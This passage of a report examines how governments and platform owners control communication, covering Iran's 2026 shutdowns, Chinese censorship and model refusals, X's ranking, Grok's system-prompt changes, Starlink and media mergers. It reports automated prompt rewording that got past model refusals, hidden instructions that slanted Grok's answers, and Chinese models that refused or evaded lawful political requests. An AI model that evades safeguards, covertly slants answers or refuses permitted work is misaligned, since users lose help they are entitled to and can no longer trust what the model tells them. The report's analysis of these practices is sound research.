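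On X, by contrast, opinions changed measurably within seven weeks. A feed supplies political posts every day without users having to raise the subject. It also leads people to follow new accounts, which keep supplying similar posts. A chatbot conversation usually creates no comparable source of further content. Because people still follow the new accounts after the original influence is removed, an experiment that removes it can find no effect even though adding it had one.

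Researchers also measure different things. Most ask about opinions, which can change without changing behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information, the kind that best changes opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action. Facebook's voting message produced hundreds of thousands of votes without trying to change anyone's opinion. The undecided voters in India told researchers what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they did it.

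Persuasion can have a large effect on the people it reaches but a small effect on an election if it reaches few voters. Suppose a company's chatbot openly argues about politics with 2% of voters and changes the votes of 21% of them, or 0.42% of all voters. Secret persuasion that changed the votes of 1% of the people it reached would have the same effect if it reached 42% of voters. In both cases, the gap between two candidates would change by 0.84 points, because each switched vote is a loss for one and a gain for the other.

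The size of the audience matters as much as the strength of the argument, which gives the feed an advantage over the chatbot. X's ranking had a smaller effect on each person than an open conversation with a chatbot did, but it was the default setting, and three-quarters of the participants were already using it when the study began. Neither kind of influence would decide an election with a comfortable margin. Experiments on individuals can understate the effect because they don't count the friends a participant later persuades. They may also overstate it, because the opposing side has no chance to respond.

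### What nobody can assign at random

Researchers cannot randomly assign platforms to owners, and in the search and chatbot experiments they chose the bias themselves. The Sinclair study of local television is therefore still the closest evidence on what owners do.

The experiments on X illustrate how hard it is to tell whether an owner caused a ranking's political tilt. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranking favored conservative posts in 2023, when Elon Musk owned the company, but Huszár and colleagues had found that it favored the right under the previous management. A system that ranks by engagement might do this without instructions from anyone, for instance if angry posts get more replies and one side writes more of them. The two studies used different methods in different years, so they can't show whether the change of owner strengthened or weakened the tilt.

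## How governments use automated control: censorship, surveillance and shutdowns

Governments are easier to study than platform owners in one respect, because many of them state openly what they want to restrict, so researchers don't have to guess whether a pattern is deliberate. Government tools differ in how much they automate. In an internet shutdown, officials make one large decision and machines enforce it, whereas a language model that declines to help with a petition does so without anyone having looked at the request.

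### How an internet shutdown works

The internet consists of separate networks that exchange routes, which are announcements of the addresses each network can reach. A government that controls its country's connections abroad can order operators to withdraw their routes, so that data from outside can no longer reach their networks. Egypt did this in January 2011. The method is crude because it also cuts off banks, ministries and the government's own spokespeople.

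A newer shutdown method leaves the routes in place and uses filters at the border to discard the data. Officials can give the filters a whitelist of users and services to let through. People still decide on the shutdown and the list, but software applies both to every piece of data.

The digital rights group Access Now and its partners counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (*KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*). Conflict was the most common trigger for the third year in a row, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026). The total is only a rough measure of government control, because a cut in one district can count as much as a national blackout. India's shutdowns, for example, are almost all regional, according to the Internet Society (2026). The Internet Society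 also warns that deliberate cuts are becoming harder to tell from other disruptions.

### Iran's two shutdowns in 2026

Anti-government protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025 and grew sharply on 8 January. That evening, internet traffic into the country fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours. Madory (2026) reports in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* that networks abroad still had routes to about 98% of Iran's ordinary addresses, so something at the border must have been blocking the traffic. He explains that keeping the routes let the government readmit selected users while everyone else stayed offline.

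The government also cut text messages, landlines and the National Information Network, a domestic network it had spent more than a decade building so that the country could function without the outside world. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), from the Georgia Tech monitoring project IODA, cites a report that the shutdown looked rushed because it disabled this network and the unrestricted SIM cards of favored users. But some favored users were soon online. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes state-aligned news outlets that kept posting on Telegram and X, and a government adviser who gave video interviews to foreign broadcasters.

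Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, Google Search by 18 January, and broader access on 27 January. On 12 February, traffic was still at 59% of its earlier level.

A second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large amount of internet traffic, Iran's traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level and did not recover noticeably until 26 May, 87 days later. Even then it peaked at 40% of the year's maximum, and more than 90% of web requests came from Tehran. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that in late June users said Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even through a VPN, a service that disguises which sites a person visits.

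Estimates of the cost differ, partly because they count different things. In January, an Iranian industry body put direct losses at more than $20 million a day (Şanlı, 2026, *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily*). The communications minister put the figure for the whole economy at about $50 million (Baghishov, 2026, *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts*). For the second shutdown, Iran International quotes the same minister's estimate of more than $35 million a day and a Chamber of Commerce representative's estimate of up to $80 million, including indirect damage. Over 87 days, these would add up to roughly $3 billion and $7 billion.

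Even the higher figure is less than a dollar a day for each of Iran's 90 million people, but the losses were not evenly spread. Filterwatch estimates that about 10 million people depend on the digital economy for their livelihoods. According to SBS, the government said during the January blackout that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks offline. The second shutdown lasted more than twelve weeks. In April, officials reduced the damage to some firms when they began selling selected businesses a service called "Pro Internet", described in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026). Cost therefore limits how long a government will keep a country offline, but in Iran the limit was much longer than the three-week warning suggested.

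Iranians found several ways around the January blackout. Volunteers used smuggled terminals for Starlink, a privately owned satellite service, to share connections with thousands of people. This was risky, since a recent law treats using Starlink as espionage, punishable by death. Others used the comments under state-approved news articles to post settings for getting past the filters. Filterwatch also says that a messaging app that needed only the domestic network connected hundreds of thousands of people, although it says elsewhere that the government had shut that network down too. Madory supports such efforts but writes that no amount of these tools can restore service to 90 million people.

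### Censorship by private companies in China

A shutdown blocks almost everything, including messages the government would have gladly allowed. Chinese censors are more selective, and the government leaves much of the work to private internet companies. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state sets the political boundaries and each company turns them into rules for its own products. A company has a reason to delete too much, because it risks punishment if it leaves up a forbidden post but loses little if it deletes a harmless one.

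For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, and later checked which ones were gone. They then compared the deletion rate during each sudden burst of discussion about a particular event with the rate at other times.

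When the event might bring people together to act, such as a protest, the rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points. For government policies and other news, it fell slightly. These figures come from a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. During events that might bring people together, censors deleted about 80% of posts, whether they supported or criticized the state, compared with about 10% of posts on other topics.

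This pattern makes sense if rulers fear crowds more than complaints, since people are more willing to act once they know that others will. Even a post that supports the government can draw a crowd, and the government can't be sure what the crowd will do.

Other scholars think the Communist Party mainly bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy, according to *Dilemma of Criticism*. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a large protest also damages the Party's legitimacy. The method may also make censors look more tolerant than they are, because it detects only posts that appeared and then vanished. It misses criticism that a filter blocked before publication or that the writer thought too risky to post. The study also does not measure automation, since company employees still deleted many posts by hand at the time.

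Censorship can work even when people have an easy way around it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment with 1,400 university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017. The researchers gave some students free access to the uncensored internet, but access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news. So for four months, the researchers also paid some of the students about $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

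These students kept reading after the payments stopped. According to Lantern, they spent 3.4 more minutes a week on leading foreign news sites than students given only access, and by the end 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep the service. They became more pessimistic about China's economy, more skeptical of the government and more likely to plan to study abroad. Averaged across everything the researchers measured, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 56th.

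The news did not spread far beyond the students who read it. If a student had read about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly (Lantern). Chen and Yang calculate that, with demand and sharing this low, Chinese censorship could survive even if many more citizens got uncensored access.

The experiment is strong evidence that hiding news changes what people believe, because students who started reading the censored news changed their minds. It also suggests that a censor doesn't need to stop everyone, because a small inconvenience keeps out people who aren't looking for the news, and the few who are looking have trouble passing it on. But students in Beijing are not typical citizens, and telling a researcher that they trust the government less doesn't mean they would join a protest.

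### Buying facial recognition after protests

Facial recognition lets police identify people who attended a protest. It does not carry or select messages, but it gives the government feedback about people whom censorship failed to keep at home. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese officials buy facial recognition for this purpose and whether it works.

They combined three kinds of records:

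- 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news articles.
- Nearly 3 million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.
- The software that 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms registered, and their exports.

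They then followed each prefecture, a large local district, quarter by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases had hardly increased before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

Something else, such as a local economic crisis, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect using only the differences in unrest that they could predict from the weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers, but it gives police no other obvious reason to buy software. The effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

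They used the weather again to test whether facial recognition reduces protest, because police buy it where they expect trouble, which makes a direct comparison of cities misleading. Weather that usually favors unrest produced less of it where police had already accumulated more of the technology. Similar technology bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so it is less likely that the result is explained by some cities being richer or more modern.

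The weak point is that the researchers counted news reports of protests instead of the protests themselves. If police who buy surveillance also keep more protests out of the news, the count would fall even if people protested as much as before. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest. This fits poorly with King, Pan and Roberts's results, although those concern social media, not news articles. A better reply is that a count from Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese government does not control, shows very similar levels of unrest.

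The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after its first police contract in a period of high unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. It was also about three times as likely to begin exporting. Police spending on local repression in China can therefore fund better tools that other governments can buy. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

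### What Chinese language models refuse to do

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu and colleagues tested which political requests Chinese models refuse. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent activity, varying where it took place (China, a foreign democracy or an invented town), whether the user wanted to organize other people or only to research and write, and whether the user supported or opposed the government. Requests about different places were otherwise identical.

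| Type of request (in English) | Refused by four Chinese models | Refused by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented town | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organizing other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Researching or writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers asked about Chinese cities instead, it declined and referred the user to official channels.

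Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organize people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests to write in its favor. This resembles the focus on blocking collective action that King, Pan and Roberts found on social media. But the models also refused 42% of requests to write something critical without organizing anyone, which is more than the earlier study would suggest.

When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labeled those involving criticism 95% of the time, so their refusals were not caused by mistaking criticism for organizing. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most requests about organizing people in China. Companies may be choosing broad restrictions because they could be punished for a mistake, although the experiment can't show why the models behave this way.

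It also cannot show that Chinese law caused the pattern. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, even though their developers do not have to follow Chinese rules for models they offer outside China. Regulation may still explain why the Chinese models refused so much more often than the American ones.

Refusals are also easier to miss in Chinese. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 18. But 23% of the answers were evasive or gave only part of the help requested, compared with 2% in English. A user who gets a vague answer may think the model is simply weak. Outsiders have more trouble tracking these omissions than counting deleted posts, because only the user sees the chatbot's answer.

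A government can also influence a model through its training data, without giving the developer orders. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hannah Waight and others that found state-controlled media in the text used to train language models. Training on such text can make a model describe a country's leaders and institutions more favorably. A government that fills the web with its own articles and deletes those of its critics could therefore affect models built by foreign companies it has no power over.

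### Evasion, leaks and governments that fell

People can get around restrictions on chatbots as well. Liu and colleagues used software that kept rewording a political request, up to 64 times, until the model complied. It got the Chinese models to answer 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused, compared with 40.7% for the American models. This shows that a determined person can get an answer, but few users would try this hard. Even with free access to the uncensored internet, the students in Beijing didn't seek out sensitive news until researchers paid them to.

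In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of internal files leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet filtering systems to governments abroad. Such leaks help engineers design better ways around the filters, but the filters stay in place.

Some governments have lost power soon after cutting people off:

- Egypt disconnected the internet in January 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later.
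- Bangladesh cut access during student protests in July 2024, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled in early August.
- Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned five days later, after protests in which police killed demonstrators.

These cases show that controlling communication networks is not always enough to keep a government in office. They don't show that shutdowns usually fail, because leaders tend to order shutdowns when they are already in danger of losing power. Iran's government survived both of its shutdowns in 2026, but it also used mass violence against protesters, so its survival is weak evidence that shutdowns work.

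Censorship can also mislead rulers, as Nora and Minc warned. Liu and colleagues suggest that Chinese censors may have tolerated some criticism because it reveals corrupt officials and failed policies. A model that refuses to help write a complaint suppresses that information as well as the threat the complaint poses. So far this is mainly an argument about incentives, because the researchers tested models and did not examine what officials knew. If the argument is right, a government that delegates censorship to cautious companies will become less well informed as their products become more popular.

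### Keeping power and gaining more

The Iranian government and the Chinese Communist Party had enormous power before they had these tools. A shutdown that prevents a revolution preserves an existing concentration of power, but it doesn't give the rulers new influence. Most of the evidence on governments is about preserving power in this way.

Chinese police agencies that bought more facial recognition technology later hired fewer staff and shifted toward skilled desk jobs that use it. If this continues, the government will depend on fewer people who could refuse an order to break up a protest.

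Iran's whitelist gives officials a new way to reward and punish people, by granting internet access that was once sold to anyone and withdrawing it from those who displease them. According to Filterwatch, merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce now have to verify their identity in person, register their internet addresses and sign a pledge about their conduct to get approved access.

Control has also shifted within the Iranian state. Filterwatch reports that security and military bodies now decide who can use the international gateways, while the civilian communications ministry carries out their orders. During the January shutdown, the government removed the chief executive of Irancell, a large mobile operator. Public reports suggested he had resisted the shutdown, but people in the industry said he had disagreed only about how to carry it out. His replacement has close ties to the defense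 ministry.

It is too early to say whether these gains will last. When access began to return in May, a hardline member of parliament called the reopening illegal, according to Arab Times' *Iran Official Says Internet Shutdown Losses Cannot Be Recovered* (2026). In September, First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref said filtering weakened the state's security because so many people used VPNs to avoid it. By then, the authorities had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*. The same month, lawmakers received a new bill to tighten censorship, which critics compared to one the government had abandoned after a public outcry (RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*).

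## How private owners use control of platforms, satellites and chatbots

Private owners rarely admit to favoring themselves or their allies, so outsiders have to compare leaks, published code and statistical patterns with what the owners say. Much of the recent evidence concerns Elon Musk and the family of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle.

### Musk's posts on X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In February 2023, his post supporting the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl did worse than a similar one from President Joe Biden. Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers change the ranking to boost his own posts (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024). He seemed to confirm this with a picture of a woman labeled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labeled "Twitter". The ranking code that the company published in March 2023 contained a label for Musk's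 posts, next to labels for Democrats and Republicans. The company said it had used the labels only for statistics, and it removed them.

This is fairly good evidence that an owner used a ranking system for his own benefit, although he gained attention rather than a political result. It also casts some doubt on the idea that a handful of engineers is enough, since about 80 people took part and the story reached journalists within days.

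The more serious suspicion concerns the 2024 election. Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic compared engagement with Musk's posts and with those of other prominent political accounts, including Tucker Carlson's and Kamala Harris's, between 1 January and 25 October.

| Increase since July 2024 | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's gain relative to the others |
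|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Musk's view counts rose to 2.38 times their earlier level and the others' rose to 1.57 times, so his rose about 52% relative to theirs.

Graham and Andrejevic emphasize retweets and likes, but Musk's gain relative to the other accounts was largest in views. A change to the ranking could explain this, because it would show his posts to people with little interest in them. His sudden political fame could also explain it. Musk gave more than $100 million to a group promoting Trump and handed out $1 million a day to selected registered voters, which gave people who had never cared about his opinions a reason to look at his posts. The comparison accounts don't control for this, because none belonged to a billionaire who had just joined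 a campaign.

Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* describes a preliminary study whose second phase compared Republican-leaning with Democratic-leaning accounts. The Republican-leaning accounts had gained more visibility since July. But under Musk, X has restricted researchers' access to data, and even from complete view counts they could not tell why the software showed a post to someone. X did not answer a request for comment.

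New accounts are a better test because they follow nobody, so the platform chooses most of what they see. Graham and Andrejevic cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found that X showed new users a large amount of political content, which disproportionately favored Trump. This could still happen without an order from Musk if Trump's supporters were the most active users.

Musk campaigned openly to influence the 2024 election, but it is uncertain whether he also used X's ranking of posts to do so. The randomized study of X's feed suggests that ranking can shift some users' opinions, but nobody has shown that it changed the election result.

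### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, answers many questions publicly on X. Like most chatbots, it receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before each conversation. The operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed one employee, and the company removed the line. On 14 May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed the instructions without authorization, and it began publishing them. In July, the instructions encouraged Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims, and it soon produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The company apologized and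 said that a code update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, attribute the changes to Musk. They note that he had publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence, and they describe the South African claims as a deliberate attempt to promote his agenda. Musk did complain publicly, and he had made similar claims about South Africa himself, but his agreement with the inserted message doesn't prove that he ordered it. xAI blames an unnamed employee.

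Either the owner or one employee acting without anyone's approval changed what a chatbot told its users. Which account is true hardly matters for the question of scale.

Users noticed quickly because the May version made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction to describe one tax proposal slightly more favorably, and only when someone asked about it, might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The known cases may therefore be the ones that were easiest to notice. They show that somebody tried to exert political influence and did change Grok's answers, but nobody measured whether those answers changed users' minds.

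### Safety methods as a censor's tools

Ball and Hackemann draw a more general conclusion. Alignment means making an AI system behave according to human intentions and values. Researchers developed its methods largely to prevent harm, for instance to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb. But the methods work equally well for other intentions, so every improvement also helps someone who wants a model to hide a massacre or praise a president. They compare three places where a developer can intervene:

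| Intervention | Access needed | Computing needed | Ease of change | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The original training process | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Later training on preferred answers or written rules | The model's parameters | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| Instructions and filters during use | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

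China provides examples of all three. Companies there remove forbidden material from training data. The internet regulator reportedly requires them to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also saw the Chinese model Yi-large finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a separate filter had caught it.

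According to Ball and Hackemann, Musk wanted a less "politically correct" Grok and in July 2025 got one that praised Hitler, the kind of literal obedience Wiener feared. Better alignment methods would have given him a chatbot that reflected his views without embarrassing him. Poor control over models has so far limited what their owners can do with them, as well as endangering users.

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China has, so it doesn't depend on alignment research. They also consider the objection that democracies have courts and laws against some forms of manipulation, and reply that many countries lack these laws and that they are hard to enforce against foreign companies. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop the government from dictating a model's opinions, but it might protect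 a company that slants its own model.

Ball and Hackemann reject a halt to alignment research because poorly aligned models can help criminals or harm vulnerable users. They prefer competing models and standard tests of what each one suppresses. Someone more worried than they are might want the research to stop, seeing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) as "freedom insurance", much like VPNs under internet censorship.

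This definition of misuse is very broad. It includes decisions that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge those decisions, so it might cover a chatbot that recommends headphones made by its owner. The argument is strongest for political topics, where a company can offer no safety reason for the restriction.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, gives him control over a network that carries other people's communications. SpaceX switched the service on in Ukraine in February 2022, within hours of a request from a government minister, and the army came to depend on it. By late 2025 Starlink had roughly two-thirds of all working satellites in orbit, by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's count. Its share of the world's communications is smaller, because most of them travel by cable. But soldiers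 at the front can't use cable, so in Ukraine the lack of a substitute mattered more than the number of satellites.

In a 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that in September 2022 Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. By Musk's own account, a private citizen decided whether Ukraine's military could use his network for an attack.

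The other dispute is harder to settle. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that Musk had ordered Starlink shut off in parts of Ukraine, including areas of the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. Reuters also reported that at least a hundred terminals lost their connection and that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. Ukraine recaptured the area later that autumn, so any effect on the war was probably temporary.

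SpaceX engineers can change Starlink coverage for a whole region at once through a software setting. In early 2026, SpaceX used this control to help Ukraine, working with its government to limit service to registered terminals. This cut off Russian units that had been using Starlink.

The Crimean case is clearer evidence that Musk influenced events than anything known about X or Grok, because he didn't have to persuade anyone. However, he influenced a military operation, not an election.

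### Satellites, social network and chatbot in one company

Musk's xAI bought X in March 2025 and merged with SpaceX in February 2026. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that it took that name in July. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, but Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Musk still has 84% of the votes. In late November, SpaceX and Tesla were negotiating a merger that could leave him with about 74% of the votes in the combined company, still enough to outvote all other shareholders.

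One person, Elon Musk, has the final say over SpaceX's satellite network, the X feed and the Grok chatbot. These could strengthen one another, since posts on X can supply Grok with information and SpaceX can fund both X and Grok if advertisers leave. But common ownership does not prove that Musk has used the satellites to help X, or the other way around.

Owning several communication companies can also make an owner more vulnerable. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, blocked X after it refused to remove certain accounts and failed to name a legal representative. He also froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to collect X's fines, although the two were separate companies. The court couldn't easily reach X abroad, but it could seize money from Starlink, which had customers in Brazil. X gave in and returned after more than five weeks.

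### TikTok's American company

In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or have the app banned, mainly because lawmakers feared that China's government could use it for surveillance or propaganda. TikTok signed an agreement with investors in December 2025, as NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported, and the transfer took place in January 2026. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi-based MGX, each received 15% of the business. ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to Techdirt, and other investors hold the rest.

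These percentages don't fully show who controls the feed. ByteDance licenses the recommendation system to the new joint venture, which retrains it on American users' data, while Oracle stores the system and checks its security. The joint venture has formal authority over the algorithm, and Oracle owns only a minority stake in it. *Media Capture*, a report by MediaJustice, a group that campaigns against media consolidation, therefore overstates Oracle's power when it states that the company controls the algorithm for 170 million Americans. But Oracle has more influence than an ordinary 15% shareholder because it holds the code and inspects changes to it.

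Within days of the transfer, some TikTok users complained that videos criticizing federal immigration agents were getting no views and that they could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data center. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether the company was suppressing criticism of Trump. Neither the complaints nor his announcement establishes that TikTok censored users.

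A power failure should have affected cooking videos about as often as political ones, while suppression should have affected mainly political ones and continued after the power returned. The company has the records needed to compare the two explanations. Counting complaints would be misleading, because users who post about politics are more likely to interpret a technical fault as censorship. Political influence through the new company is possible, but these events don't show that anyone attempted it.

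The American government also gained some influence over the outcome, because the president had to approve the new owners. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that government lawyers now considered TikTok acceptable on official devices, although a separate law bans apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, thinks ByteDance's 19.9% stake still counts as ownership and that the original security fears were therefore never serious. The lawyers' interpretation isn't absurd, since people don't normally say a minority shareholder owns a company. But an owner who depends on such interpretations has a reason to stay on good terms with the government.

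### The Ellison family's news networks

Larry Ellison's son David runs Skydance. According to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros*, Skydance bought Paramount, which owns CBS, for $8 billion in 2025 and completed its $81 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, on 6 October 2026. Including debt, the second deal cost nearly $111 billion.

People, not ranking software, choose what CBS and CNN broadcast. The purchases still matter here because the same family is now connected to two large newsrooms and, through Oracle, to a feed that can determine how many people see those newsrooms' reports and their competitors'.

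In 2025 Paramount agreed to pay Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit over the editing of an interview on the CBS program *60 Minutes*, and the Federal Communications Commission approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount a few weeks later. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about CNN's coverage of the Iran war and told reporters that the sooner David Ellison took over the network, the better. These events resemble the policy favors in Besley and Prat's model, but their order doesn't prove an exchange, and Trump has continued to criticize CBS under its new owner.

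David Ellison promises complete editorial independence. He has said that his company has not talked to political leaders about news, except to say that it wants to be in the business of truth and trust (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *CNN now has a new owner*). When CNBC asked him about editorial decisions, he referred the questions to Mark Thompson at CNN and Bari Weiss at CBS News (Knapp, 2026, *David Ellison Insists Corporate Will Stay Out of Editorial Decisions*).

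However, an owner who chooses the editor may never have to give an order. In December 2025 Weiss, whom Skydance had appointed, postponed a *60 Minutes* report about Venezuelans the United States had deported to a prison in El Salvador. The correspondent called the decision political. Weiss said the report needed more work, and CBS broadcast it in January. The motive is disputed, and the delay is weaker evidence of an owner's influence than the change in Sinclair's local news, which researchers could compare with competing stations.

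As part of a settlement with states that had sued to stop the Warner deal, Skydance must create a News Editorial Independence Board of five experienced journalists to handle disputes between the newsrooms and management. But the company's directors, chaired by Ellison, will appoint the journalists, who will report to them. The deadline for creating the board falls after the November 2026 congressional elections. Colorado and Washington joined the settlement but refused to endorse the terms for the board.

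Investment funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates expected to hold nearly half of the company's equity without voting rights. Critics fear the funds could influence the company behind the scenes. Even without votes, they could refuse to finance its next purchase, but so far this is only a possible route to influence.

### Platform creep

The legal scholar Arun, in *Restricting Platform Creep*, offers a framework for such cases. She uses "super platforms" for firms whose influence on knowledge, culture and policy extends beyond their own services, and examines Facebook, TikTok and Twitter. "Platform creep" has three features:

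- Platforms gain control over how people communicate and associate as they use more algorithms and AI.
- Social media and AI companies influence older institutions that produce knowledge, such as the press and universities.
- They also influence the laws that govern them and the debate about what those laws should be.

Arun argues that regulation tends to fail if it deals with only some of these. Antitrust law can make a company smaller but doesn't change its industry's practices, and platform rules don't address companies' political influence. The European Digital Services Act gives extra duties to platforms with very large numbers of users. Arun instead looks at how much other institutions depend on a firm, which better explains why Twitter mattered to politicians and journalists even though Facebook had many more users.

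The word "creep" suits gradual dependence better than it suits outright purchases. MediaJustice describes Google and Meta funding hundreds of newsrooms and says that Google killed a California bill that would have replaced voluntary funding with a tax. It compares this to the 1960s, when newspapers that depended on cigarette advertising were slow to report the dangers of smoking. Such dependence can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Musk and the Ellisons gained control of X, CBS and CNN through a few purchases, made on known dates, that regulators had a chance to examine.

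Arun's framework is also better at describing how influence could accumulate than at measuring it. A newsroom that takes Google's money may investigate Google less, but without that money it might have closed. Influence is similarly hard to measure in the Ellison cases. AT&T announced its purchase of Time Warner, CNN's owner, in 2016 amid warnings about media consolidation, but it later sold the company, so owning CNN did not give it lasting influence.

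### What limited the owners

Courts delayed the Warner deal but did not stop it. In July 2026, a federal judge temporarily halted the merger at the request of 12 states (California Attorney General, *Quiet on the Set! Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical, Early Win*, 2026). The companies then agreed to wait until June 2027 or a court ruling (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger*). The September settlement instead let them finish in October. The federal Department of Justice had already closed its investigation, concluding that the merger was unlikely to harm competition or consumers. Brazil's block on X was more effective because X lost users and money every day until it complied.

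In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for violations that included misleading blue checkmarks, a poor public record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The fine was small compared with the $44 billion Musk paid for the company, and it did not concern political bias. But enforcing researchers' right to data could matter more than the fine, because it would address the main weakness of outside audits.

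In July 2023 Musk said that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. A company that relied on advertising might have had to change its policies or its chief executive. Musk could afford the losses, and X survived as part of a larger business. Besley and Prat's model does not include an owner who can pay for influence with another company's earnings.

Employees disclosed information more often than they resisted. The account of the 80 engineers became public, but their work apparently went ahead. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that Twitter's staff had shrunk from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, which left fewer people who could object or talk to a journalist.

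Some users left X and TikTok, an option that a Ukrainian unit relying on satellite internet at the front did not have. Bluesky, a competitor of X, passed 20 million accounts in November 2024. After TikTok's transfer, the rate at which Americans deleted the app rose by nearly 150% for several days, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, but the number of active users hardly changed. People who leave lose contact with those who stay, so each user has a reason to wait for others to leave first.

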